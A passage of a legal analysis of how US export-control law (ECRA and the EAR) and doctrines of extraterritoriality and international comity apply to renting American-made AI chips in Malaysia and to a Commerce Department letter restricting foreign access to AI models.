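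A judge first looks for a clear sign in the statute that it applies abroad. If there is one, the statute covers foreign conduct, within whatever limits Congress set. If there isn't, the judge asks whether the case counts as domestic anyway. That depends on the statute's "focus", meaning what Congress was trying to regulate or protect. In *Morrison* the focus was the purchase and sale of shares. The sales took place in Australia, so the investors lost, even though much of the alleged fraud happened in Florida.

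The U.S. Supreme Court made the second step stricter in *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023). Hetronic, an American company, makes remote controls for construction machinery. A former distributor, Abitron, began putting Hetronic's brand on its own products in Europe and sold them mostly to customers outside the United States. A jury awarded Hetronic about $96 million under American trademark law, and an appeals court upheld the award for all the foreign sales.

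The justices unanimously threw that decision out but split five to four on the test, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* explains. The majority held that the conduct relevant to the statute's focus had to happen in the United States, and that harm felt there was not enough. The other four would have let Hetronic sue over foreign sales that were likely to confuse American customers.

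If ECRA mentioned only exports from the United States, *Abitron* would be a serious problem for BIS. A sale of chips from Johor to Singapore might damage American security, but it would happen abroad.

### The words that extend ECRA abroad

Section 4812 of the U.S. Code directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", including reexports and transfers by foreigners. An in-country transfer is defined as one "within the same foreign country", so the section cannot apply only domestically. The presumption against extraterritoriality therefore gives the Malaysian company little help.

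Under *RJR Nabisco*, the next question is what limits Congress set. Three limits in ECRA matter here. There must be an item, someone must export, reexport or transfer it, and the item must be subject to US jurisdiction.

ECRA does not define the last of these. BIS reads it to include chips that Taiwanese factories make with American machines. The company could argue that this reading lets BIS set the limits of its own power.

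History supports BIS on this point. The export statute that ECRA replaced also covered goods "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" (U.S. Code, *Foreign policy controls*, 2017). BIS and its predecessors had applied a direct product rule under the older laws since 1959. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), ECRA wrote long-standing BIS policies into law and required no change to the EAR.

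That supports the narrow rule that existed in 2018 better than the much broader ones BIS has written since 2020. But in 2024 Congress passed the No Technology for Terror Act, which covers foreign-made goods going to Iran and takes its definition of "direct product" from the EAR section that contains BIS's rules. By then that section included the Huawei, Russia and advanced computing rules. Congress didn't expressly approve all of them, but it would be odd for Congress to borrow the definition if it thought BIS had no power to write them. The H100s in Johor are very probably within ECRA as well as the EAR.

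### Is a service an item?

ECRA defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology", which covers a chip but not an hour of computing on it.

Congress did give BIS some power over activities and services, but in narrower terms:

| Provision | Whose conduct it covers | What BIS can control |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4812(a)(1) | Anyone's, in any country | Exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction |
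| Section 4812(a)(2) | US persons', in any country | Activities relating to certain weapons and to foreign military, security or intelligence services |
| Section 4813(d) | US persons', in any country | Exports and support, including services, for certain weapons and nuclear projects, even if the item is otherwise outside ECRA |

The Malaysian company is not a US person, so only the first row applies to it. An American cloud company's subsidiary is also a foreign person for these purposes if it is incorporated in Malaysia, though its American employees are covered. Congress could have included such subsidiaries, as it did in the part of ECRA on foreign boycotts, which counts foreign companies controlled by American ones as US persons.

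A lawyer for the company would argue that Congress considered services, chose which to cover and left out renting computing power. BIS can answer that it controls the chips and the service is only its reason for doing so.

### The November rule against the definitions

BIS's answer works well for new shipments. If a server maker wants to send 100 racks to Frankfurt, there is an item and an export, and BIS can require a licence because of what the recipient will do with the racks. ECRA also directs BIS to apply its controls regardless of the type of transaction behind the shipment.

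The U.S. Code requires Commerce to keep a list of threatening end uses, based on a policy covering weapons, terrorism, military programmes and attacks on infrastructure. A Chinese retailer's customer-service model doesn't obviously belong on that list. But BIS can instead rely on its power to require licences for controlled items, which does not depend on the list.

The chips already in Johor are a harder case. BIS treats the rental as an in-country transfer, which ECRA defines as a change in an item's "end-use or end user" within one foreign country. On one reading, both the old and new users must be in Malaysia, which would exclude a firm using the chips from Singapore. The rental isn't a reexport, because nobody ships or transmits the chips, so it may meet neither definition.

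BIS could reply that the words about the country describe where the item is, and the chips stay in Malaysia. The computing also happens there, wherever the customer is. That is a fair reading of "end-use", though it still depends on treating a new customer as a new use. It is a weaker reading of "end user", because the EAR defines that term as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and the Singapore firm receives no chips.

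The rule's statutory basis is weakest for the 90-day deadline on services that were already running. BIS might cite ECRA's catch-all power to take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, but that is a poor basis because the power is for carrying out controls on the movement of items, and continuing an existing service involves no movement or change.

### The June letter and the procedure for new technologies

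The presumption against extraterritoriality hardly matters for Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, because the letter told an American company what it could do with models on its own servers. The dispute is over whether letting someone use those models counts as an export.

In one respect, ECRA gives the government more room here than in Johor. Congress wrote that in-country transfer "means" a change of use or user, but that export "includes" shipments out of the country and releases to foreigners inside it. Courts usually treat "means" as introducing a complete definition and "includes" as introducing examples. A government lawyer could therefore argue that ECRA's definition of export also covers other activities, such as online access.

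But in both listed examples, the recipient gets an item or the information in it. A chatbot user gets neither, and courts tend to read a general term in line with its examples. For foreigners in the United States, the definition names only "technology or source code". The exclusion of compiled programs therefore has a basis in the statute, and BIS couldn't easily remove it by amending its regulations.

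One of Lutnick's two stated authorities, section 4817 of ECRA, comes with a procedure. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the President to set up a regular process, involving Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, to identify technologies that are essential to national security. The process must take account of three things:

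- how far other countries have developed the technology
- what controls would do to its development in the United States
- whether controls would actually limit its spread

It must also include a period for public comment.

Commerce then controls the technologies identified this way. It may use interim measures, and the section gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example. So Congress plainly allowed letters like Lutnick's, and the section doesn't require Commerce to consult the public again before sending one. But the power covers only technology already identified through that process.

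Nothing public shows that the agencies had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic released three days before the letter. The government might cite BIS's 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies, which included AI. But AI is a very broad category, and treating that request as identifying two particular models eight years later would be a stretch.

When Commerce sets the level of control, section 4817 also requires it to consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. An unexplained licence requirement for every foreigner is little evidence that Commerce considered these factors. Congress also declared a policy of using export controls "only to the extent necessary", although courts rarely enforce such general statements on their own.

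The government can rely instead on section 4813(a)(15), which lets BIS tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a licence and, unlike section 4817, does not mention emerging technologies. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick also cited uses the same kind of notice. The missing procedure may therefore not invalidate the letter. But section 4813(a)(15) covers only licences "to export", so the original dispute remains.

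Another obstacle in ECRA is the Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials, which Congress carried over from IEEPA. Harvard Law Review calls the amendment a limit that Commerce's rules lack, but section 4813(b) bars BIS from controlling exports that the amendment protects, and section 4817 repeats the bar for emerging technologies. The amendment might not protect model weights, because it has an exception for some material that the government already controlled for export on security grounds. It would be more useful to a customer who wanted ordinary answers from Fable 5.

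### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which BIS wanted from Congress, would settle much of this. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, but the Senate has not.

The bill would make "remote access" a separate category of controlled activity under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The term would cover a foreign person who accesses an item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would also add remote access to section 4813(a)(15), so BIS could restrict it with an is-informed letter.

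With those changes, BIS would no longer have to describe the Johor rental as a transfer. It could also require the Singapore firm to get a licence to rent chips in Texas, which the November rule does not restrict, and probably to use a model in Virginia.

During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill was about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But its definition covers any "foreign person", so a future Secretary could apply it to a Danish hospital after making the required finding. Commerce would have to inform congressional committees before issuing regulations, but wouldn't need their approval.

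The debate seems to help the Malaysian company. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the sponsor, Michael Lawler, said the controls "do not apply to remote access of items" under existing law. Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said US laws did not explicitly cover remote access. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51 to 0.

Courts, however, give little weight to bills that have not become law. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court called them "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. The members who spoke in January 2026 were describing a law that a different Congress passed in 2018. Congress may also pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026)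 refers to a gap that "many perceive", which is more cautious than the bill's supporters were.

BIS's own past advice is better evidence. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, partly because the agency had long told Congress it had no such power and Congress had passed tobacco laws on that understanding. When Congress enacted ECRA, BIS had been advising companies for nine years that renting out computing power was not an export. The parallel is imperfect because BIS gave its advice in letters to companies, not in testimony to Congress. But if ECRA confirmed BIS's existing policies, as BIS would argue for its direct product rules, it is hard to see why ECRA didn't confirm this advice too.

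### Who interprets an unclear statute

BIS could once have relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it, but BIS's November reading came eight years after ECRA and departed from its earlier advice.

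*Loper Bright* leaves BIS a lot of freedom because Congress gave it the job of deciding which items to list and which exports need licences, and judges would not redo those decisions. The case matters when courts interpret terms that limit BIS's power, such as "item" and "in-country transfer".

The government could also argue that *Loper Bright* doesn't apply directly. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them, and ECRA exempts BIS from most of that act. The argument probably wouldn't restore *Chevron* deference, since the Court also drew on the older principle that judges decide what the law means.

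Under a much older principle, from Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Murray v. The Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804), courts should not read a statute to violate international law if any other reading is possible. Congress had banned trade with France, and an American naval captain seized an American-built ship that by then belonged to a Danish subject. Marshall held that the ban did not cover the ship. He wrote that Congress would have had to say so plainly if it wanted the restrictions on an American ship to still apply after the ship passed to a neutral foreigner.

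ECRA plainly covers reexports of American goods, so the principle can't remove them from the statute. It might narrow the statute's reach over foreign-made items, because "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" can be read in more than one way. International law generally lets a state regulate its own territory and citizens, as well as foreign conduct that threatens its security. Many governments reject the idea that a product carries the nationality of the tools used to make it.

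BIS would rely on the security ground, which fits advanced chips for a Chinese military laboratory much better than ordinary phone parts for Huawei.

### Major questions after the tariff case

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans.

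In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA did not let the President impose tariffs. The government had relied on his power to "regulate" imports. It had collected more than $200 billion under the tariff orders, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

The six justices in the majority did not agree on the major questions doctrine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by two others, thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

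The dissenters, led by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs, because the President has some constitutional powers of his own there and Congress often wants to give him flexibility when it legislates on foreign threats. Requiring unusually clear wording might therefore defeat what Congress intended.

Roberts rejected that argument for tariffs because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, but he expressly left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Export controls are a closer case because they deal with military threats, which are partly the President's responsibility, while the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. When the old export statutes lapsed, presidents relied on IEEPA instead of claiming a power of their own, which suggests they thought they needed authority from Congress.

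A challenger's more immediate problem is finding enough votes. Three justices think the doctrine doesn't apply in foreign affairs, and three more struck down the largest tariffs in decades without needing it. The other three might apply it to export controls but have not said they would. The doctrine would also be easier to use against the June letter, the first use of export controls to cut off access to an AI model, than against direct product rules, which go back to 1959.

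The part of Roberts's opinion that all six justices joined, which relied on ordinary reasoning about the text, is more useful to the Malaysian company. Congress had listed IEEPA's powers in detail without mentioning tariffs, and no president had found a tariff power there in almost 50 years. Similarly, Congress left computing services out of ECRA's definition of an item, and for more than a decade BIS told cloud companies that it did not control those services.

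## Weighing the interests of other countries

Even if a court agrees that ECRA lets BIS control the rental in Johor, the Malaysian company can argue that the United States should hold back, because the chips are in Malaysia, the company is Malaysian and Malaysian law allows the deal. This is an argument from comity, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987) as the "spirit of cooperation" in which judges approach cases that touch other countries' laws and interests. American judges have disagreed for 50 years about how much comity requires of them.

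### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

A country needs some link to an event abroad before international law lets it regulate the event. American lawyers usually look for the accepted links in a Restatement, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement does not bind courts, but they often follow it. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, from 1987, gives these grounds:

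- Territory: a country can regulate what happens within its borders, and the people and things there.
- Effects: it can regulate conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home.
- Nationality: it can regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere.
- Protection: it can regulate certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is "directed against the security of the state" or a few other state interests.

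Any country can also punish a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, without a link of its own.

Malaysia has the first and third grounds for regulating the rental in Johor, since the computing takes place in Malaysia and the company is Malaysian. The United States has neither. BIS does select customers by nationality, because its rule depends on whether their parent company is in China or another restricted country, but that link would let China regulate them, not the United States.

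The effects ground is better for Washington, though the harm is less direct than in the antitrust cases where American courts developed it. When foreign companies fix prices, American shoppers pay more. A model trained in Johor would harm the United States only if it was capable enough, reached someone dangerous and helped that person do something they couldn't otherwise have done.

The protective principle fits best, and lawyers traditionally use it for acts such as spying or counterfeiting a country's currency. Renting chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory comes fairly close to such acts, but renting them to a firm that trains a shopping assistant does so only if any addition to China's computing power counts as a threat. BIS nearly takes that view, since its rule applies to most restricted customers regardless of how they use the chips.

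### Can a chip be American?

The EAR rely on another link, the item itself: its American origin, or the American tools that made it.

European governments have long objected to American export controls that apply abroad. In 1982, protesting against controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Communities argued that goods and technology have no nationality, though people and companies do. On this view, a turbine in Scotland is for Britain to regulate.

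The American reply relies largely on consent. The United States didn't have to let the turbine leave, and a buyer who takes it knowing the conditions has accepted them. Controls would also be useless if the first buyer could resell to anyone the next day. The Europeans answered that a government shouldn't use private contracts to acquire powers over foreigners that international law doesn't give it.

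The consent argument is reasonable for a server that left Texas under a licence, but much weaker for the H100s in Johor, which a Taiwanese factory made and which may never have been in the United States. The factory accepted conditions on its American machines, but those conditions reach the rental only if they pass to the chips, then to the Malaysian company that bought them in 2024, and then to the company's use of them two years later.

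The Restatement (Fourth), which the American Law Institute published in 2018, describes the underlying test as a "genuine connection" between a country and what it regulates. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (2021), Cedric Ryngaert points out that some territorial links may be too slight to count, such as when a dollar payment between two foreigners passes through accounts at American banks. An H100 chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia lacks even that brief contact with the United States.

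American origin alone is a doubtful basis for jurisdiction, and the direct product rules are easier to defend when a security interest also supports them. For a chip used lawfully in a Malaysian hospital, the United States has little basis for jurisdiction beyond the American origin of the tools used to make it.

This objection matters more between governments than in an American court. As Ryngaert notes, American judges apply a clear statute even if it breaks international law, so the objection can help the company only where ECRA is unclear.

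### Timberlane's list

Most American decisions on weighing foreign interests come from antitrust suits, in which a company sues its rivals for damages. Timberlane, an Oregon lumber business, had bought a stake in a mill in Honduras. It accused Bank of America and others of using old debts to get Honduran court orders against the mill, having guards and troops shut it down, and getting its manager jailed. Timberlane alleged that they wanted to keep its lumber out of the United States. The trial judge dismissed the suit, partly because he saw no direct and substantial effect on American trade.

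The Ninth Circuit's *Timberlane Lumber Co. v. Bank of America* (1976) revived it. The appeals court thought that looking only at effects was incomplete, because conduct that affects American trade affects other countries' trade as well, and may affect it more. A judge who finds an effect should go on to ask whether American interests are strong enough, compared with those of other countries, to justify applying American law. Childress and Silberman (2024), in *Prescriptive Comity*, set out what the court told judges to compare:

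1. the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy
2. the nationalities and locations of the parties
3. how far either country could get its rules obeyed
4. the effects in the United States compared with those elsewhere
5. whether anyone meant to harm American commerce
6. whether the effects were foreseeable
7. the importance of conduct in the United States compared with conduct abroad

Another appeals court expanded the list to ten factors in 1979. The Timberlane trial judge weighed the interests in 1983 and dismissed the case again.

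Several of these factors would favor the company in Johor, particularly the second and seventh. The third is difficult for BIS, since Malaysia can send inspectors to the site and the United States can't.

The Ninth Circuit thought judges needed to be especially careful in private suits, where the executive has had no chance to consider foreign relations. Export controls come from the executive, so BIS can argue that the government has already weighed other countries' interests. That argument is more convincing for the November 2026 rule, in which BIS gave reasons for adding Malaysia, than for Lutnick's unexplained June letter to Anthropic.

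### Section 403 in Johor

The American Law Institute went further and presented balancing as a duty under international law. Under section 403 of its Restatement (Third), a country may not regulate when doing so would be unreasonable, even if it has one of the accepted grounds for jurisdiction. Judges weigh eight factors to decide whether it would be unreasonable.

The executive branch disliked the project. According to a State Department (1985) letter, the Institute delayed final publication by a year after requests from Attorney General Edwin Meese and Acting Secretary of State Kenneth Dam. The department's Legal Adviser was among those who disputed that international law required judges to balance countries' interests at all.

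Here is how the factors might apply to the rental of 1,000 H100s.

| Factor in section 403 | In favour of the US control | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Link to US territory | The model could strengthen China's armed forces, which would affect American security | The chips, the company and the computing are in Malaysia |
| Links to the people involved | The control is meant to protect Americans | The company is Malaysian and its customer is Singaporean, with a Chinese parent |
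| Importance, and acceptance by other countries | Washington treats advanced chips as a leading security concern, and Malaysia also controls their export | Malaysia's export permits don't cover renting |
| Justified expectations | The company signed its customer after the rule took effect | It bought the chips without needing a licence, when BIS's published advice was that renting was not an export |
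| Importance to the international system | Without a control on rentals, companies can get round controls on sales | Cross-border computing services depend on predictable rules |
| Consistency with international traditions | Countries have long controlled strategic goods | They have rarely told foreigners how to use goods in their own country |
| Another country's interest | Malaysia wants to keep its access to American chips | Malaysia has its own data-centre industry to regulate |
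| Likelihood of conflict | Nothing in Malaysian law requires the rental | Washington forbids what Malaysia allows |

Two fair-minded judges could fill in this table identically and still disagree about the result, because section 403 gives the factors no weights.

Two judges weighing these interests would probably disagree first about security. One would accept the government's view that Chinese access to computing power is dangerous, reasoning that courts can't assess intelligence about military AI. She would find the effect on the United States substantial and give it more weight than the location of the chips. The other would ask what this customer plans to train, and if it were a shopping assistant, he would find the link to American territory speculative.

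The two judges would also disagree about what Malaysia's own rules imply. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting high-performance American AI chips, including shipments that only pass through the country. The first judge could take this as proof that Malaysia shares the American aim and would be unlikely to resent help with it. The second could reply that Malaysia considered the problem and chose to control exports but not rentals, so the American rule overrides a choice Malaysia was entitled to make.

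I would side with the first judge on expectations, because a company that signs a customer weeks after a rule forbids the deal can't claim to be surprised. My answer would be different for an operator whose Chinese customer arrived in 2024 and who relied on BIS's advice when it built the site.

Certain facts could lead the judges to agree. Both would probably uphold the control if the Beijing parent supplied the Chinese army, and both might find it unreasonable to apply the rule if the customer wanted 760 chips for one weekend to translate hotel reviews.

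Section 403 also covers cases where two countries both regulate reasonably but their rules conflict. Each country should then weigh the other's interest as well as its own, and defer if the other's is "clearly greater". The Malaysian company would struggle to show that Malaysia's interest meets this test. Malaysia has a real but modest interest in one rental contract, and American officials would describe their own interest as a matter of national defence.

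### A court that refused to balance

The appeals court in Washington rejected this kind of test while the Institute was still drafting section 403. The case was brought by Laker Airways, a British airline that sold cheap transatlantic tickets and at its peak carried one in seven scheduled passengers between the United States and England. Laker went into liquidation in February 1982 and sued in Washington, accusing its rivals of cutting their fares to ruin it and then persuading its lenders to withdraw a rescue loan.

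British Airways and others asked the English courts to order Laker to drop the American suit. Two more defendants, the Dutch airline KLM and the Belgian airline Sabena, wanted to do the same, but the American trial judge forbade it. On appeal they argued that he had shown too little respect for the English courts.

In *Laker Airways v. Sabena* (1984), the D.C. Circuit upheld his order, with one judge dissenting. It accepted that both countries had good grounds to regulate but refused to decide whose interest was greater. It thought that many of the factors repeated the test for whether a country had grounds to regulate. The factors that might decide between two countries, such as how widely the world accepts a kind of regulation, were political, and judges had no special ability to assess them. The court also found that balancing had seldom led American judges to give way, and so had done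 little for relations between countries. It reasoned that diplomats could bargain over such conflicts but that judges, who "are not politicians," could not.

That reasoning favours BIS more than it favoured Laker. The executive had taken no position on Laker's private suit, but an American court hearing a case about Johor would be considering a rule the executive wrote. Many challenges to federal agencies are heard in Washington, where D.C. Circuit precedents bind trial judges.

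Its preference for diplomacy is also somewhat persuasive here, because governments do negotiate over chips. Malaysia could seek an arrangement like the United Arab Emirates', but diplomacy gives the Malaysian company no say of its own. If Malaysia decides that access to American chips matters more than one operator's contract, nobody will raise the company's case.

### Hartford Fire and the "true conflict"

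The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in 1993. Nineteen states had accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of conspiring with American insurers to force changes in the standard liability policies sold to American businesses. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done in London.

The history of the case is the best evidence that balancing is unpredictable. The trial judge applied the Timberlane factors and dismissed the claims because of the conflict with British law and policy. The Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and reversed, finding that only one of them favoured declining jurisdiction.

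In *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let antitrust claims against London reinsurers proceed, without weighing the comity factors. Justice David Souter wrote that the only substantial question was whether there was a "true conflict" between American and British law. He found none, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that American law prohibited, so they could have obeyed both.

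Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the other four, applied section 403 and thought it clearly weighed against the American claims. William Dodge, a law professor who worked on the case as a clerk to Justice Harry Blackmun, is unconvinced. In *Throwback Thursday*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, he shows that Scalia quoted the half of the first factor that favoured Britain (where the conduct took place) and omitted the half that favoured the United States (where the effects were felt). Scalia did the same with the second factor and left out three others altogether.

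Two foreign governments supported the reinsurers for different reasons. Britain endorsed balancing the countries' interests. Canada told the Court that judges shouldn't weigh those interests, and that the country where the conduct happens should always prevail in a conflict. Canada's rule would suit Malaysia well, but it would also stop Malaysia from objecting to harm caused by conduct abroad.

Under Souter's test, the Malaysian company has almost no argument. It can obey both countries by turning the Singapore firm away, so there is no true conflict, and Malaysia's wish to let the deal happen doesn't matter. Most export controls would also pass the test, because they forbid sales that governments rarely order companies to make. The result changes if a country makes it illegal to obey the American control.

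The company has a slightly better argument in the federal government's own brief in *Hartford*. According to Dodge, the government said a conflict also exists where obeying American law would frustrate a foreign government's clear policies. The company could cite that position to BIS if Malaysia had formally adopted a policy that its data centres must serve all lawful customers, but not if Malaysia merely permitted the rental.

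*Hartford* leaves some room for argument, because the majority assumed, without deciding, that judges may decline an antitrust case out of comity. It also involved only antitrust suits by states and private parties. But if foreign interests couldn't defeat a state attorney general's antitrust claim, they are unlikely to defeat a national security rule.

### Reasonableness as a way of reading statutes

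The Court next took up the question in a case against a global cartel of vitamin makers. The cartel had overcharged buyers around the world by $7 billion, according to the scholar Ralf Michaels, cited in Transnational Litigation Blog (2022). Some plaintiffs had bought their vitamins outside the United States, in countries such as Ecuador, but wanted damages under American law because the cartel had also raised American prices.

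In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against foreign buyers who had sued a cartel under U.S. antitrust law. The Court reads unclear statutes to avoid unreasonable interference with other countries' authority. It reasoned that Congress could reasonably protect American buyers from a foreign cartel, even though that interfered with other governments, but had little reason to protect buyers in Ecuador from harm that was independent of any effects in the United States. The buyers had suggested that judges consider comity, or respect for other countries' authority, case by case, but the Court found this "too complex to prove workable".

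*Empagran* kept comity but moved it to an earlier stage, when a judge decides what a statute covers. Because this happens once, everyone in the same position gets the same answer. This suits export controls better than *Timberlane*'s case-by-case balancing, because a company must know before it ships whether it needs a licence.

In the Johor rental, the definition of an in-country transfer is unclear. BIS would argue that covering the rental is as reasonable as protecting American vitamin buyers, because it serves an American interest in keeping computing power from China. The company's stronger argument would be that BIS itself sees little danger in some uses. BIS's rule excludes recommender systems but requires a licence for a Chinese retailer's customer-service chatbot above the threshold. If the chatbot is equally harmless, American security does not justify interfering with Malaysia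 over it.

That argument is reasonable but unlikely to succeed. A licence requirement lets BIS find out which customers are harmless, and a court would probably see having to apply for one as a modest interference.

In 2018 the Restatement (Fourth) followed the Court and replaced section 403 with a principle that American judges may read limits into federal statutes out of comity. It also concluded that governments' practice did not support balancing as a rule of international law. Dodge was a Reporter, one of the professors who drafted its part on jurisdiction, so in criticising balancing he is also defending his own work.

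Ryngaert agrees with the drafters about governments' practice. He looked for cases supporting such a rule and found only *Empagran* and a 1982 German decision on a tobacco merger, while the European Court of Justice had dismissed the idea in 1988. But he objects to treating reasonableness as a question of what Congress meant, because Congress mostly legislates for American interests. Interference with another country can then be "reasonable" whenever it serves an American interest, even if the other country's interest is greater. He would base reasonableness on general principles of international law, such as proportionality and the duty not to intervene in other countries' affairs.

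Under section 403, Malaysia's government could have complained that the United States had weighed the interests wrongly. Under the Restatement (Fourth), it has to argue that the United States has no genuine connection to the chip rental, which is much harder to show when the stated reason is security. On Ryngaert's view, Malaysia could accept the connection and still complain that a ban on renting out more than 757 chips is out of proportion to the danger.

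### Records kept in Johor

American judges still weigh countries' interests case by case when they decide whether someone must hand over evidence from abroad. In *Aérospatiale*, people hurt in the crash of a small French aircraft sued its makers, which the French state owned, and asked for design documents. The makers wanted the Supreme Court to require Americans to try the procedures in the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty, before using ordinary American ones.

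The U.S. Supreme Court refused to adopt a general rule and told trial judges to look at the facts of each case. It offered five factors from a draft Restatement as a guide.

Suppose the Justice Department prosecutes an American server maker for selling to Johor without a licence, and wants the Malaysian company's records. The company has an office in California, so the court can give it orders. The factors might come out like this:

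1. Importance to the case: high, because the contract with the Singapore firm shows who was going to use the chips.
2. How specific the request is: a request for that contract is much easier to justify than one for every customer's login history.
3. Whether the information originated in the United States: it didn't, which helps the company.
4. Other ways to get it: the department could ask the Malaysian authorities, if they would help in time.
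5. Important interests on each side: the United States wants to enforce a security control, and Malaysia wants to protect its customers' confidentiality.

A judge would probably order the company to hand over the contract, but might not order it to hand over the login histories until the department had tried to get them through Malaysia. Comity therefore helps the company more against the request for documents than against the control itself, because a judge can narrow the request but has no similar middle option when deciding whether a rental needs a licence.

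Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for four justices, wanted judges to try the treaty first in most cases. He feared that judges would weigh the countries' interests badly because they know little about foreign legal systems. His worry applies to the example, where an American judge would have to estimate how quickly Malaysian officials respond.

### When a foreign government gives the order

A company may also have a defence if a foreign government forced it to break American law. In a 1970 case about Venezuelan oil, a refiner sued suppliers that had refused to sell to it. The suppliers won because Venezuela had forbidden the sales. The judge reasoned that a company that obeys such an order is in effect carrying out the government's act.

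A foreign government's approval of the conduct is not enough for this defence to succeed. In an earlier case, Swiss watchmakers had made private agreements that restricted competition. Their government knew of the agreements and approved of the results, but the defence failed because Swiss law did not require the agreements.

Dodge thinks *Hartford* is best understood as endorsing this defence, and that judges shouldn't treat it as permission to balance countries' interests. Under the Restatement (Fourth), he explains, the company must show that it would probably have faced severe penalties for disobeying the foreign law, and that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. An appeals court in New York dismissed price-fixing claims against Chinese makers of vitamin C on the ground that Chinese law required them to coordinate prices. Dodge criticises that decision because the companies had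 met neither condition.

In Johor, a letter from a Malaysian minister welcoming the rental would not protect the company, just as official approval did not protect the watchmakers. Malaysia would have to order the company to supply the Singapore firm, and the company would have to face a real prospect of losing its operating permit or paying a heavy fine if it refused. To show good faith, it would also have to ask Malaysia for an exemption and apply to BIS for a licence before giving the firm access.

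Even then, the defence might not work against BIS. Courts developed it mainly for antitrust suits and disputes over evidence, and the EAR contain no general exception for companies that act under foreign orders. A judge could still find it unfair to punish a company for something it had no real choice about, but BIS would not have to license the company's future chip shipments.

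## When another country's law forbids compliance

The company in Johor can satisfy both governments by turning the Singapore firm away. Some European companies have had fewer options, because a court or minister at home ordered them to deliver goods that the US government had told them to withhold.

### Trailers for China

In the 1960s the American embargo on China also bound foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. The French truck maker Berliet ordered many trailers from Fruehauf-France, which it planned to export to China. Shareholders linked to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit held most of Fruehauf-France. When US officials began to investigate, the Fruehauf group told Fruehauf-France to cancel the order. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to sue.

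The subsidiary's French directors took the American ones to court. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of the subsidiary's exports. Cancelling the Berliet contract would have exposed the subsidiary to more than five million francs in damages, and more than 600 people could have lost their jobs if it collapsed. The Americans replied that a court had no jurisdiction to interfere in running a company on behalf of its minority.

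The commercial court ordered Fruehauf-France to complete the contract and put a temporary administrator in charge, and in May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision. The US Treasury, which ran the embargo, then accepted that Detroit no longer controlled the subsidiary and dropped the matter.

The French judges did not have to decide whether an American embargo could apply in France, because they relied on company law, under which a majority may not ruin the company for its own reasons. This worked because the embargo depended on who controlled the seller, whereas BIS's controls depend on the chip. Even if a Malaysian judge replaced the whole board in Johor, the H100s would still be subject to the EAR.

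### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's government declared martial law to crush the Solidarity trade union. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to build its compressor stations, many of which would use rotors from General Electric.

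In June 1982 President Reagan extended the US ban on selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. It now covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign companies making equipment under American licences, even if they had signed their Soviet contracts before any ban existed. The administration argued that the licensees had consented. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that, since the early 1950s, American technology licences had carried a clause requiring the buyer to follow US rules on resale.

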